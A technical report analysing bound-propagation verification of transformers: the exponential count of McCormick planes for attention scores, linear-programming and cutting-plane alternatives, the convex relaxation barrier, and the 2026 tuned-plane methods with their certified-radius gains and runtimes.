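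None of the 2^d planes is redundant if the entries of the query and key vary independently. Whether A_h or B_h is larger depends only on the sign of s_h + t_h, where s_h and t_h are the scaled distances for that product. Every pattern of signs occurs somewhere in the region, and at such a point one combination is larger than all the others, so leaving it out would loosen the bound there.

A full list of planes is already impractical for the models in the published experiments. Shi and colleagues split vectors of length 256 among 4 heads, and Liu and colleagues split vectors of length 512 among 8, so d = 64 in both cases. The lower bound of one score then has 2⁶⁴ planes, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Each plane has 128 coefficients and a constant, so at four bytes per number the list would fill almost ten billion terabytes. TinyBERT has vectors of length 312 and 12 heads, so d is only 26. Its 67 million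 planes per score would take up about 14 gigabytes, but a 32-token sentence has 12,288 scores in each layer.

A smaller set of planes can't give the same bound. *Jointly Constrained Bilinear Programming* (Al-Khayyal, 1986) uses the sum of the larger planes as the convex envelope of a whole dot product over a box, which is the highest convex function that stays below the dot product there. This follows from the triangle argument. Because the d products share no variables, the point can be written as an average of corners separately for each product, and the averages can then be combined. The envelope has 2^d distinct flat pieces, so any shorter list of planes in the same variables is looser somewhere.

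### Scores that share a query or a key

The envelope stays tight for one score because no two of its products share a variable. But within a layer, scores in the same row share a query, and scores in the same column share a key. When a later step combines such scores, even the full set of McCormick planes can be loose.

Take two queries and two keys of length 1, all in [−1, 1], and let the rest of the network compute

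q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ − q₂k₂ = q₁(k₁ + k₂) + q₂(k₁ − k₂).

The expression is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, so its minimum lies at a corner, where every variable is 1 or −1. At any corner one of the two brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The true minimum is therefore −2. The McCormick planes give

|q₁ + k₁| + |q₁ + k₂| + |q₂ + k₁| + |q₂ − k₂| − 4,

which falls to −4 when all the variables are 0. At that point the lower and upper McCormick bounds are 8 apart, while the tightest convex enclosure of the whole expression is only 4 thick.

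*Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (2015) examines how large this ratio can become for sums of products that share variables. With n variables, it can grow in proportion to √n, so no constant limits it. Even a verifier that could keep every combination of planes would therefore have the tightest convex bounds on each score, but not on the layer as a whole.

### How further layers multiply the choices

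Carrying the planes backward through several operations multiplies the number of combinations again. Let s and t now stand for two scores, each the dot product of vectors of length 2, and suppose a later operation multiplies s by t. (Softmax would come in between, but it has products of its own and so only adds to the count.)

The product st has two lower planes, each affine in s and t. To express one of them in terms of the queries and keys, the verifier replaces s with one of its four lower planes if the coefficient of s is positive, or one of its four upper planes if it is negative. It does the same for t. This gives up to 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations, or 2⁵, for a calculation with five products in total. If the network then adds two such results with no products in common, the sum has up to 32² = 1,024 combinations.

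In general, a backward pass through P products leads to as many as 2^P affine lower bounds on the margin. If the layers contain P₁, P₂, …, P_L products, the total is

2^(P₁ + P₂ + … + P_L).

The exponents add up across layers, so the numbers of combinations multiply.

Only products whose two factors both vary count towards P. If one factor is fixed, its half-width is 0, the two lower planes coincide and the bound is exact. When only one word changes, the only first-layer score whose query and key both vary is the changed token's score with itself. That score involves 64 products in each head of Shi and colleagues' models, or 256 across all heads. From the second layer on, every token varies, so for a 32-token sentence all 32² × 256 = 262,144 products count in each layer. These figures exclude the products inside softmax and the products of weights and values.

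For an image classifier whose pixels may all change, even the first layer is far too large for this approach. One layer of ViT-Base has about 60 million products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values, and two to the power of 60 million has about 18 million digits.

### When fewer combinations matter

The count is 2^d per score when all the query and key entries can vary independently. If only a few input numbers can change, most sign patterns never occur.

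Suppose r input numbers may change, and the queries and keys are affine functions of them. This holds in the first layer of Shi and colleagues' models, where a linear map produces both from the word vectors. The point where product h switches from one lower plane to the other is where s_h + t_h = 0, and s_h + t_h is now an affine function of the r inputs. With r = 1 the switch is a single point on a line, with r = 2 it is a line in a plane, and in general it is a flat boundary of dimension r − 1. The d boundaries divide the input space into at most

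C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, r)

regions, where C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from d. Inside each region a single combination of planes is the largest, so the verifier needs no more combinations than there are regions. For d = 64 the limits are:

| Input numbers that may change | Combinations needed per score, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 2,081 |
| 3 | 43,745 |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ |
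| 64 or more | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

So the growth is mild for a perturbation with one or two degrees of freedom, such as a uniform change in an image's brightness. But the limit does not help with the perturbations in the published text experiments, which change far more than d numbers. Changing one word vector changes 256 numbers in Shi and colleagues' models, where d = 64, and 312 numbers in TinyBERT, where d = 26. Beyond the first attention layer, queries and keys are no longer affine functions of the input, so the count of regions no longer applies in this simple form.

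### The same problem in ReLU networks

Researchers knew of this growth in ReLU networks before anyone verified a transformer. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) describe it in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, which introduces the verifier DeepPoly. A ReLU whose input t can be negative or positive has two natural lower bounds, 0 and t. In the paper's example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and a neuron adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) to ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Using both lower bounds for each ReLU gives four lower bounds for the sum: 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁.

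According to Singh and colleagues, a neuron whose formula has p variables with positive coefficients and n with negative ones can have up to 2^p lower bounds and 2^n upper bounds. To avoid this growth, DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound per variable.

Attention is worse than ReLU for two reasons. First, a ReLU has two lower lines but only one upper line, so a lower bound on the margin branches only at ReLUs with positive coefficients. A product has two lower and two upper planes, so it branches whatever the sign of its coefficient. Second, a ReLU needs no relaxation if its input never changes sign, while a product needs one unless one of its factors is fixed.

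### The 2026 statement

In their May 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues give this growth as the reason for their design. They define the combined bounds as the larger of the two lower planes and the smaller of the two upper ones. They reject these bounds for verification because propagating them would mean handling "exponentially increasing planar bounds", and running time would also grow exponentially. Their method instead fuses the two planes into a single tunable plane.

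Neither the main text nor the appendices derives or measures this growth. Every verifier in the experiments uses one plane per product, so the results don't show how much time the combined bounds would take or how much precision they would add. The count of 2^d planes per score supports the first half of the statement. The second half, about running time, holds for a verifier that lists the planes one by one. A verifier could instead use extra variables, which can give a short description of a shape with exponentially many faces. *Extended formulations for convex hulls of graphs of bilinear functions* (2017) applies this approach to sums of products.

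## Can the exponential growth be avoided?

The exponential growth comes from writing the bound as a list of planes in the queries and keys. A verifier can compute the same bound without the list, in time polynomial in the size of the network. Either way, the bound encloses each product separately, which limits its precision.

### One extra variable per product

A linear program minimises an affine function subject to affine inequalities. To build one for a dot product, replace each product q_h k_h with a new variable w_h and require

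w_h ≥ A_h, w_h ≥ B_h, w_h ≤ C_h, w_h ≤ D_h,

where A_h and B_h are the lower McCormick planes and C_h and D_h are the upper ones. The lower bound on the score is the minimum of Σ w_h/√d. For any given query and key, the smallest w_h that the inequalities allow is the larger of A_h and B_h, so the program has the same minimum as the full list of 2^d planes. For d = 64 it needs 64 extra variables and 256 inequalities, where the list has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ planes.

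In the earlier example with two products and all variables in [−1, 1], the program minimises w₁ + w₂ subject to

w₁ ≥ −q₁ − k₁ − 1, w₁ ≥ q₁ + k₁ − 1,
w₂ ≥ −q₂ − k₂ − 1, w₂ ≥ q₂ + k₂ − 1,

and the upper inequalities, which make no difference here. Its minimum is −2, the same as with all four combined planes.

The doubling starts when a verifier removes the w's. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes backward bound propagation as a form of Fourier–Motzkin elimination, the classical method for removing variables from a system of inequalities. If each variable has one lower and one upper bound, each removal replaces one affine bound with another. If each variable has two of each, every removal can double the number of bounds. A linear program avoids the doubling by keeping the variables.

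The same construction covers a whole network. Linear layers become equations, and each nonlinear operation adds a variable and a few inequalities. The linear program therefore grows in proportion to the number of operations and can be solved in polynomial time.

### How large the program is

A program of polynomial size can still be very large. Suppose an encoder has the depth and width of ViT-Base, with 12 layers and vectors of length 768, and its input is 128 tokens that may all change. Computing the attention scores in one layer takes 128² × 768 products, about 12.6 million, and multiplying attention weights by values takes as many again. Over 12 layers this comes to about 302 million products. To check one input against one rival class, the program therefore needs 302 million extra variables and 1.2 billion inequalities, not counting those for softmax and the feed-forward layers.

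The planes also depend on the ranges of their factors. Finding the tightest range for a number by linear programming takes two programs, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. With 12 heads, each layer has about 295,000 query, key and value entries, 197,000 scores and 197,000 attention weights. This requires roughly 16 million programs across all layers, although those for the early layers are smaller.

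General-purpose solvers already struggle with much smaller networks. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) notes that these solvers scale poorly with network size even for ReLU networks, which led researchers to design specialised methods.

### One mixed plane can be enough

A verifier can also reach the program's minimum with a single plane per product. For any α between 0 and 1, the mixture

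(1 − α)A_h + αB_h

is an average of two valid lower planes, so it is a valid lower plane too. Bound propagation can use it like any other plane, and the number of planes doesn't grow.

In the example with two products, the mixture for each one is (2α − 1)(q + k) − 1. Its lowest value over the square is −1 − 2|2α − 1|, so the two products together give

−2 − 2|2α₁ − 1| − 2|2α₂ − 1|.

Setting both α's to 0 gives the fixed choice of Shi and colleagues and a bound of −6. Setting both to ½ makes each plane the constant −1 and gives a bound of −2, which matches the linear program's.

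This works in general because of linear-programming duality. Start with the last products in the network, and let Λ_h be the coefficient of w_h in the margin. Let z stand for all the earlier values, F for the set of z that the earlier relaxations allow, and r(z) for the part of the margin that doesn't involve these products. If every Λ_h is positive, the linear program computes

min over z in F of [ r(z) + Σ Λ_h max(A_h(z), B_h(z)) ].

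(A negative Λ_h calls for the smaller of the two upper planes, and the argument is the same.) The larger of two numbers is also the largest mixture of them, so this equals

min over z of max over α of [ r(z) + Σ Λ_h ((1 − α_h)A_h(z) + α_h B_h(z)) ].

Here α may depend on z. In bound propagation, the verifier has to fix α before it minimises over z, which reverses the order:

max over α of min over z of [ the same expression ].

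Reversing the order can never raise the value, so every choice of α gives a valid bound. Here the two orders give the same value by von Neumann's minimax theorem, because the expression is affine in z for fixed α and affine in α for fixed z, and both variables range over closed, bounded, convex sets.

Once α is fixed, the verifier minimises a single affine function of the earlier values over F. It can treat the preceding operations the same way, with their own α's, back to the input. The best joint choice of the α's therefore attains the value of the linear program.

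Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved this kind of duality for feed-forward networks. Their result explains the ReLU example earlier, where a lower line of slope 0.5 gave the true minimum and slopes of 0 and 1 both failed. The connection to products is direct, because, as Liu and colleagues point out,

max(A, B) = A + ReLU(B − A).

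Replacing the ReLU with its lower line α(B − A) turns the right-hand side into (1 − α)A + αB. Choosing a mixture of two planes is therefore the same problem as choosing the slope of a ReLU's lower line.

### When the mixture reaches the program's value

The best α depends on what the verifier is trying to bound. In the earlier example with q = x, k = 4 − x and x in [1, 3], the two upper planes for qk are 2x + 1 and 9 − 2x. The best mixture for bounding qk from above is α = ½, which gives the constant 5. The best choice for bounding qk − 2q from above is α = 0, which gives 2x + 1 − 2x = 1, the true maximum. With α = ½, the bound on qk − 2q would be 5 − 2x, which reaches 3. To be sure of matching the linear program, a verifier therefore needs a separate α for every product and every quantity it bounds.

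For the 12-layer encoder, this means 302 million α's for one margin, the same as the number of extra variables in the linear program. If every score in the last layer had its own α's for the 11 layers before it, the total would be about 10¹⁴. A verifier can share α's between scores to save memory. The bounds remain valid but may no longer match those from the linear program.

The argument also assumes that the linear program and the propagation method use the same fixed intermediate bounds, and that these bounds don't exclude any point that the earlier relaxations allow. The second assumption matters because the four McCormick inequalities together keep each factor within its range. For example, comparing a lower plane with an upper one gives (u_y − l_y)(x − l_x) ≥ 0, so x can't be below l_x. The linear program uses this constraint, but a backward pass takes either a lower or an upper bound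 for each product, so it loses the constraint unless the earlier layers already imply it.

The same thing happens in branch and bound, where a verifier might split a problem into the cases t ≥ 0 and t < 0 for some ReLU input t. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020) shows that tuned slopes and linear programming are no longer equivalent after such splits. It gives an example where a verifier without linear programming never reaches an answer, even after splitting every ReLU, because it can't detect that some combinations of cases are contradictory.

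### Tuning the ranges as well

Xu and colleagues introduced the slope-tuning method now known as α-CROWN. It computes the margin's lower bound, finds the bound's gradient with respect to every α, takes a step that raises the bound, and moves any α outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. On a GPU, this is roughly 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program. Every step gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound is positive. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) reports that α-CROWN underlies the top two tools in the two most recent VNN-COMPs it covers.

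α-CROWN can also get a better bound than the linear program from which it starts. A linear program needs its intermediate bounds to be fixed numbers. If l_y were a variable, the term l_y x in a McCormick plane would be a product of two variables, and the program would no longer be linear. In α-CROWN the intermediate bounds come from backward passes with α's of their own, so the gradient can tighten them along with the final bound.

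Xu and colleagues illustrate this on a ReLU network. With slopes set by a rule of thumb, bound propagation gave much looser bounds than a linear program built from the same intermediate bounds. Tuning the slopes soon made its bounds tighter than the linear program's. A new linear program built from the tuned intermediate bounds was slightly tighter still.

The drawback is that the search is no longer convex. With fixed intermediate bounds, a change of variables turns the search into the dual of the linear program, where every local optimum is global. The new variables are the weights that each plane receives in the backward pass, (1 − α_h)Λ_h and α_hΛ_h. This change of variables no longer works if the intermediate bounds also move. The mean gap between a product and its plane is ε_xε_y, the product of the two half-widths. If both half-widths depend on earlier α's, the gap contains a product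 of two varying quantities, which has the same saddle shape that makes attention hard to bound. Gradient steps can therefore stop at a point that isn't the best one. The resulting bound may be less precise, but it is still valid.

### Generating only the planes that matter

A verifier can also work with an exponentially long list of planes directly, as long as it can find the relevant ones quickly. The procedure, known as a cutting-plane method, is:

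1. Solve the linear program with only a few of the planes.
2. Find the missing plane that the solution violates most.
3. Add it and solve again, until the solution violates none.

Leaving out planes only loosens the relaxation, so the result is a valid lower bound at every stage.

For a dot product, the second step is easy. At a given query and key, the highest of the 2^d combined planes uses the larger of A_h and B_h for every h. Finding it takes d comparisons, so for d = 64, 64 comparisons find the highest of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ planes.

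In the example with two products, the plane −(q₁ + k₁) − (q₂ + k₂) − 2 alone gives a minimum of −6, where all four variables are 1. The highest plane at that point is (q₁ + k₁) + (q₂ + k₂) − 2, which equals 2. Adding it to the program raises the minimum to −2. The other two planes can't improve on this, because −2 is the true minimum.

Researchers developed this approach for ReLU networks, where it gives a tighter bound than the standard relaxation. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) considers a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1]. At the corner (1, 0), the ReLU's input is −0.5 and its output is 0. The standard relaxation allows outputs up to 0.25 there, because it uses only the value −0.5 and the overall range [−1.5, 0.5]. The tightest convex enclosure of the neuron also uses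 the position of the point (x₁, x₂), and it is exact at corners.

Anderson and colleagues describe this tightest enclosure with one inequality for each subset of the neuron's inputs, plus a variable that indicates whether the ReLU is on. None of the inequalities is redundant, so a neuron with n inputs needs 2^n of them. But one can find the most violated inequality in time proportional to n, by deciding separately for each input whether it belongs to the subset. The enclosure also has a compact description that gives every neuron its own copy of its inputs.

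The researchers compared these options on 100 robustness problems for a small digit classifier. They used a solver that branches until it has an exact answer, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem:

| Formulation | Average time (s) | Problems where it was fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Inequalities generated as needed | 174 | 81 |
| Compact, with copied inputs | 890 | 6 |
| Standard, with the solver's own cuts | 1,233 | 0 |
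| Standard, without cuts | 1,800 | 0 |

The compact description was about five times slower than generating inequalities from the exponential family. Its extra variables are also a drawback, because their number grows with the square of the layer width.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues removed the on–off variable and showed that the most violated inequality can still be found in linear time. A classical result on the ellipsoid algorithm then implies that the relaxation can be solved in polynomial time, even though it has exponentially many inequalities.

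De Palma and colleagues combined constraint generation with duality. In the dual problem, each inequality becomes a variable, and setting that variable to zero leaves the inequality out. Their Active Set solver starts with the standard relaxation and keeps adding the variables for the most violated inequalities. Their Saddle Point solver needs only memory proportional to the size of the network. As in α-CROWN, every step gives a valid bound. The solvers run on a GPU and found better bounds than an off-the-shelf solver in about a tenth of the time.

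Constraint generation would help less with attention scores than with ReLU neurons. For a ReLU neuron, the exponentially many constraints give a tighter relaxation than the standard one. For a dot product, the 2^d planes give exactly the same bound as the linear program with one extra variable per product, so generating them can save time but can't tighten the bound.

### The convex relaxation barrier

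The linear program gives the tightest bounds when each intermediate bound is computed with its own linear program. No choice of α can give tighter bounds than this version, even if the intermediate bounds are tuned too, because narrower ranges always give tighter planes. Salman and colleagues call the corresponding limit for feed-forward networks the convex relaxation barrier, and it applies to every method that relaxes each activation function separately.

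To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, they computed this tightest program for ReLU networks trained on small images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects). They solved two linear programs for every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

One experiment measured robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some ℓ∞ change of at most ε. An attack gives a lower bound on this share and a verifier gives an upper bound. An exact solver with a limit of one hour per problem gives both, and the two meet if it finishes every problem. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

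| Training | ε | Attack (lower bound) | Exact solver | Tightest linear program | Fast propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.2% | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To lower the certified error | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first row, at most 13.5% of the images are vulnerable, but the tightest linear program fails to certify 26.4%. So for at least 12.9% of the images, the network is robust but no method limited by the barrier can prove it. Solving the linear program exactly closes only about 40% of the gap between fast propagation and the exact solver's best result.

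The last row shows that the gap depends heavily on training. That network was trained to lower the error that a relaxation of this kind certifies, and the tightest program comes within three percentage points of its true error. Salman and colleagues note that the barrier may therefore not be a problem for people who can choose how to train their network. It matters more for existing networks that were not trained with verification in mind.

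A second experiment compared certified radii with the distance to the nearest successful attack, using ten images from each data set. On MNIST, the attack distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with standard training or training on attacked images, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained to lower the certified error. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for all networks. Some of this gap may come from weak attacks, so the comparison with the exact solver is stronger evidence.

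A verifier can get past the barrier by relaxing a larger piece of the network at once. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues relax each ReLU together with the affine function that feeds it. Their fast propagation method, which picks suitable inequalities from the exponentially large family as it runs, certified more images than a linear program that relaxes each ReLU on its own. Branch and bound can also get past the barrier. In the *Beta-CROWN* (2021) experiments, it produced better bounds than a single linear program and took much less time.

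If the query and key vary independently, bounding a whole attention score at once is no more precise than bounding each of its products separately, because the McCormick planes already give the tightest convex enclosure. A verifier can gain precision only by using dependencies between the values it multiplies.

### A square that goes below zero

The smallest example of such a dependency is a product of a number with itself. Let q = k = x, with x in [−1, 1]. Then qk = x², which is never negative. The two lower planes, −q − k − 1 and q + k − 1, become −2x − 1 and 2x − 1. The larger of them is

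2|x| − 1,

which falls to −1 at x = 0. The linear program therefore gives −1. So does the best mixture, at α = ½, and so does any method that generates planes from the same family.

The linear program includes the constraint that q and k are equal, but the planes have to be valid over the whole square of pairs (q, k), including the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the product is −1. The point (0, 0) lies halfway between these corners, so every convex enclosure of the product over the square must allow the value −1 there. Relaxing an operation over a box discards the relationships between its inputs, which Salman and colleagues list first among the sources of looseness in their framework.

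Dependencies of this kind are common in attention. The score of a token with itself multiplies a query and a key that come from the same vector. If the query and key weight matrices were equal, the score would be a sum of squares. For d = 64 and query and key entries in [−1, 1], its true minimum would be 0, while the planes would give a lower bound of −64/√64 = −8. The exponential in softmax turns this difference into a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. In trained transformers the two matrices differ, so the dependency is usually weaker, but each product still involves two functions of the same input.

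For an exact square, the inequality w ≥ x² would fix the bound. It is convex but not linear, so it doesn't fit into a linear program or a single backward pass. Splitting the range of x at 0 would also work, since one of the two lower planes is then the constant 0 on each half.

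## How much precision does tuning a single plane recover, and at what cost?

A verifier that uses a fixed plane for a product gets looser bounds than the linear program allows. Mixing the two McCormick planes can recover some of the lost precision without adding any planes. Two papers measured the benefit on text transformers in 2026. Huang and colleagues presented theirs at AAAI in January, and Liu and colleagues followed in May with a verifier named BuFFeT. The average certified radius grew by about 10% at most, though in the best single case it grew 3.6-fold. The most thorough tuning took up to 97 times as long as using fixed planes.

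### What α changes

Let m_x and m_y be the midpoints of the two factors' ranges and ε_x and ε_y the half-widths. As before, s and t are the scaled distances from the midpoints and run from −1 to 1. The mixture (1 − α)A + αB of the two lower planes is then

m_y x + m_x y − m_x m_y + ε_xε_y[(2α − 1)(s + t) − 1].

Only the tilt term depends on α, and it vanishes at α = ½. At α = 0 the plane is exact where both factors are smallest and loosest where both are largest, and at α = 1 the reverse is true. The mean gap is ε_xε_y for every α, so tuning leaves the average tightness unchanged and moves the looseness to a part of the rectangle where it weakens the proof less.

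Tuning this mixture predates both 2026 papers. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the fixed planes from Shi and colleagues (2020) are optimal for a single product but not for the network's final bound. They added a tunable mixture of the two planes to α,β-CROWN. Both 2026 papers compare their methods with the fixed planes but not with α,β-CROWN, so their reported gains don't show an improvement over the tunable planes of 2024.

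### BuFFeT: a ReLU in place of a minimum

Liu and colleagues arrive at the mixture through the ReLU identity given earlier. For the two upper planes, C and D, it reads

min(C, D) = C − ReLU(C − D).

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line α(C − D) never makes the subtracted term larger, so the result, (1 − α)C + αD, is still an upper bound. The lower planes also need only this line, so α is the only parameter left to choose.

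In the earlier example, with x in [1, 3] and y in [−1, 2], the upper planes are C = 2x + y − 2 and D = −x + 3y + 3. The mixture is

(2 − 3α)x + (1 + 2α)y − 2 + 5α.

Setting α = ½ gives 0.5x + 2y + 0.5. This plane lies 1.5 above xy at the centre of the rectangle, equals it at the corners (1, −1) and (3, 2), and lies 3 above it at the other two corners.

One variant of BuFFeT picks α by the area rule described earlier for ReLU networks. If the ReLU's input has range [l, u], α is 0 when |l| > u and 1 when u > |l|.

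But the paper's formula for this range always produces a tie, so the rule as written favours neither plane. In the example, C − D = 3x − 2y − 5, which runs from −6 to 6. In general it runs from −4ε_xε_y to 4ε_xε_y, and so does the difference between the lower planes. Yet this variant and the baseline gave different results in the experiments. Perhaps the code resolves ties in favour of α = 1, and so always uses the second pair of planes, or perhaps it computes a tighter range by tracing both factors back to the input. A tighter range wouldn't break the tie for the first layer's attention scores, because the queries and keys there are affine functions of the input, and the input region is symmetric about its centre.

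The other variant tunes every α by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does. If L is the lower bound on the margin, it minimises

log(1 + e^(−L)),

which falls as L rises. Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, takes the steps, and the search stops as soon as L is positive. In the earlier example with two products, ten steps that each raise both α's by 0.05, starting from 0, lift the bound from −6 to the true minimum of −2.

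### Huang and colleagues' quadratic bounds

Huang and colleagues derive the same mixture from the fact that averaging the two planes leaves the mean gap unchanged. Their parameter runs from −1 to 1 and equals 2α − 1 in this report's notation.

They also construct a second family of planes, starting from a curved bound. Among all convex quadratic functions that stay below xy on the rectangle, the one with the smallest mean gap is

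xy + (ε_y/2ε_x)(x − m_x)² + (ε_x/2ε_y)(y − m_y)² − ε_xε_y.

In scaled distances, its gap to xy is

ε_xε_y[1 − (s² + t²)/2].

The gap is zero at the four corners and ε_xε_y at the centre. Since s² and t² both average 1/3, the mean gap is 2ε_xε_y/3, halfway between the mean gap for one McCormick plane and the mean gap for both together.

Bound propagation can't handle a quadratic lower bound on xy, so the verifier replaces it with a tangent plane. The quadratic is convex and lies above all its tangent planes, so each of them is also a valid lower bound on xy. The verifier can tune the plane by moving the point of contact. For upper bounds, it uses tangent planes to a concave quadratic.

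The tangents lose the quadratic's advantage in mean gap, and some simple algebra shows that they are never better than the mixed planes. Let w be the value of s + t at the point of contact. The tangent plane is then

m_y x + m_x y − m_x m_y + ε_xε_y[w(s + t) − 1 − w²/2].

The tangent plane depends on the two coordinates of the point of contact only through their scaled sum, w. If w is between −1 and 1, the mixed plane with 2α − 1 = w has the same tilt but lies higher by ε_xε_y w²/2. If w is outside that range, one of the two original McCormick planes lies at or above the tangent everywhere on the rectangle. Only the tangent with w = 0 is also a mixed plane, the one at α = ½. The tangent family therefore doesn't contain the baseline's fixed planes, and tuning it can give a worse result than not tuning.

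Both searches use an unrestricted variable λ and map it to the allowed range with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. The tangents start at the centre of the rectangle. The mixed planes start at λ = −4 (α ≈ 0.018), very close to the baseline.

### Average gains in certified radius

Huang and colleagues trained models of the size used in 2020, with 1 to 3 layers and 4 heads. They took 20 correctly classified sentences from each data set and perturbed one word at a time, which gave 60 test cases for Yelp and 50 for SST. The table shows the average certified radii. A method wins a case if its radius is the largest, and no method wins if there is a tie.

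| Model | Norm | Fixed planes | Tangents | Mixed planes | Gain, mixed over fixed | Wins (fixed / tangents / mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | ℓ₁ | 1.1559 | 1.2294 | 1.2751 | 10.3% | 0 / 13 / 42 |
| | ℓ₂ | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% | 1 / 20 / 31 |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.0262 | 0.0269 | 0.0275 | 5.0% | 0 / 15 / 33 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | ℓ₁ | 1.0807 | 1.0779 | 1.1408 | 5.6% | 2 / 0 / 58 |
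| | ℓ₂ | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% | 4 / 0 / 56 |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.0164 | 0.0164 | 0.0173 | 5.5% | 4 / 0 / 56 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | ℓ₁ | 0.6528 | 0.6836 | 0.7148 | 9.5% | 0 / 2 / 58 |
| | ℓ₂ | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% | 0 / 2 / 58 |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.0103 | 0.0107 | 0.0112 | 8.7% | 0 / 2 / 58 |
| SST, 1 layer | ℓ₁ | 2.8586 | 2.6208 | 2.8683 | 0.3% | 22 / 0 / 21 |
| | ℓ₂ | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% | 7 / 7 / 17 |
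| | ℓ∞ | 0.0346 | 0.0320 | 0.0348 | 0.6% | 14 / 8 / 15 |
| SST, 2 layers | ℓ₁ | 2.0560 | 2.0942 | 2.1242 | 3.3% | 0 / 0 / 54 |
| | ℓ₂ | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% | 0 / 5 / 45 |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.0244 | 0.0246 | 0.0249 | 2.0% | 0 / 0 / 39 |
| SST, 3 layers | ℓ₁ | 1.5051 | 1.5246 | 1.5540 | 3.2% | 0 / 2 / 44 |
| | ℓ₂ | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% | 0 / 0 / 44 |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.0204 | 0.0205 | 0.0210 | 2.9% | 0 / 0 / 44 |

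(The 54 wins for two-layer SST must be a misprint, since there were only 50 cases.)

The mixed planes have the highest average radius in every row, but it is never much more than 10% above the baseline's. The tangents have smaller average radii than the mixed planes throughout, as expected from the algebra, and on one-layer SST their averages are about 8% below the baseline's. The tangents still give larger radii than the mixed planes in some individual cases, presumably because the two searches start from different points and neither is guaranteed to find its best planes.

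The mixed planes also do worse than the baseline in some cases, mostly on one-layer SST. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the non-convex search, since the mixed family includes the baseline's planes. The sigmoid may also contribute slightly, because it approaches α = 0 but never reaches it.

According to the paper's introduction, the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods can't verify. The experiments support a weaker claim, that one of the two tuned methods had the largest radius in about 86% of cases. In those cases there is a range of ε where the tuned planes succeed and the fixed ones fail, but on average that range is only a few per cent of the radius.

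### Best cases at six layers

Liu and colleagues tested deeper models. For each of two data sets, they verified TinyBERT and transformers with one, two, three and six layers, ten models in all. Each model had 140 tasks, 1,400 in total. Each task was to find the largest radius the verifier could certify when one word was perturbed, with the change measured in the ℓ₁ norm.

The results are given in scatter plots and box plots, and the text mainly describes the largest gains. With one layer, both variants did about as well as the baseline on SST and slightly better on Yelp. With six layers, the rule certified radii up to 1.8 times the baseline's, and the optimised variant certified radii up to 3.6 times the baseline's. On TinyBERT, the best case was about 2.7 times the baseline's radius. In the box plots, the optimised variant's median was also consistently higher than the rule's.

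The rule did worse than the baseline in a few tasks, including some on six-layer Yelp and on TinyBERT with both data sets. The optimised variant did worse in only one of 1,400 tasks, on three-layer Yelp.

The search's starting point may explain that one failure. Liu and colleagues traced the margin bound over 1,000 steps for three Yelp problems. In one, the search started from random α's, which gave a bound far below the baseline's. The bound became positive after about 100 steps but took about 600 to overtake the baseline. In another, the baseline's bound was negative, and the tuned bound became positive only after about 800 steps.

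A search that starts from the baseline's planes and keeps the best bound so far can't do worse than the baseline at any given ε. Liu and colleagues propose starting from the baseline's α as future work.

### What the tuning costs

These are Liu and colleagues' average times in seconds for one task, which includes the whole binary search for the radius:

| Model | SST, fixed | SST, rule | SST, optimised | Yelp, fixed | Yelp, rule | Yelp, optimised |
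|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.68 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 12.97 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 77.61 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

The rule adds only between 10% and 70% to the baseline's time. The optimised variant takes 34 to 97 times as long as the baseline. On six-layer SST, it takes over 16 minutes per task, or about 38 hours for all 140 tasks for that model. The baseline completes the same 140 tasks in 27 minutes.

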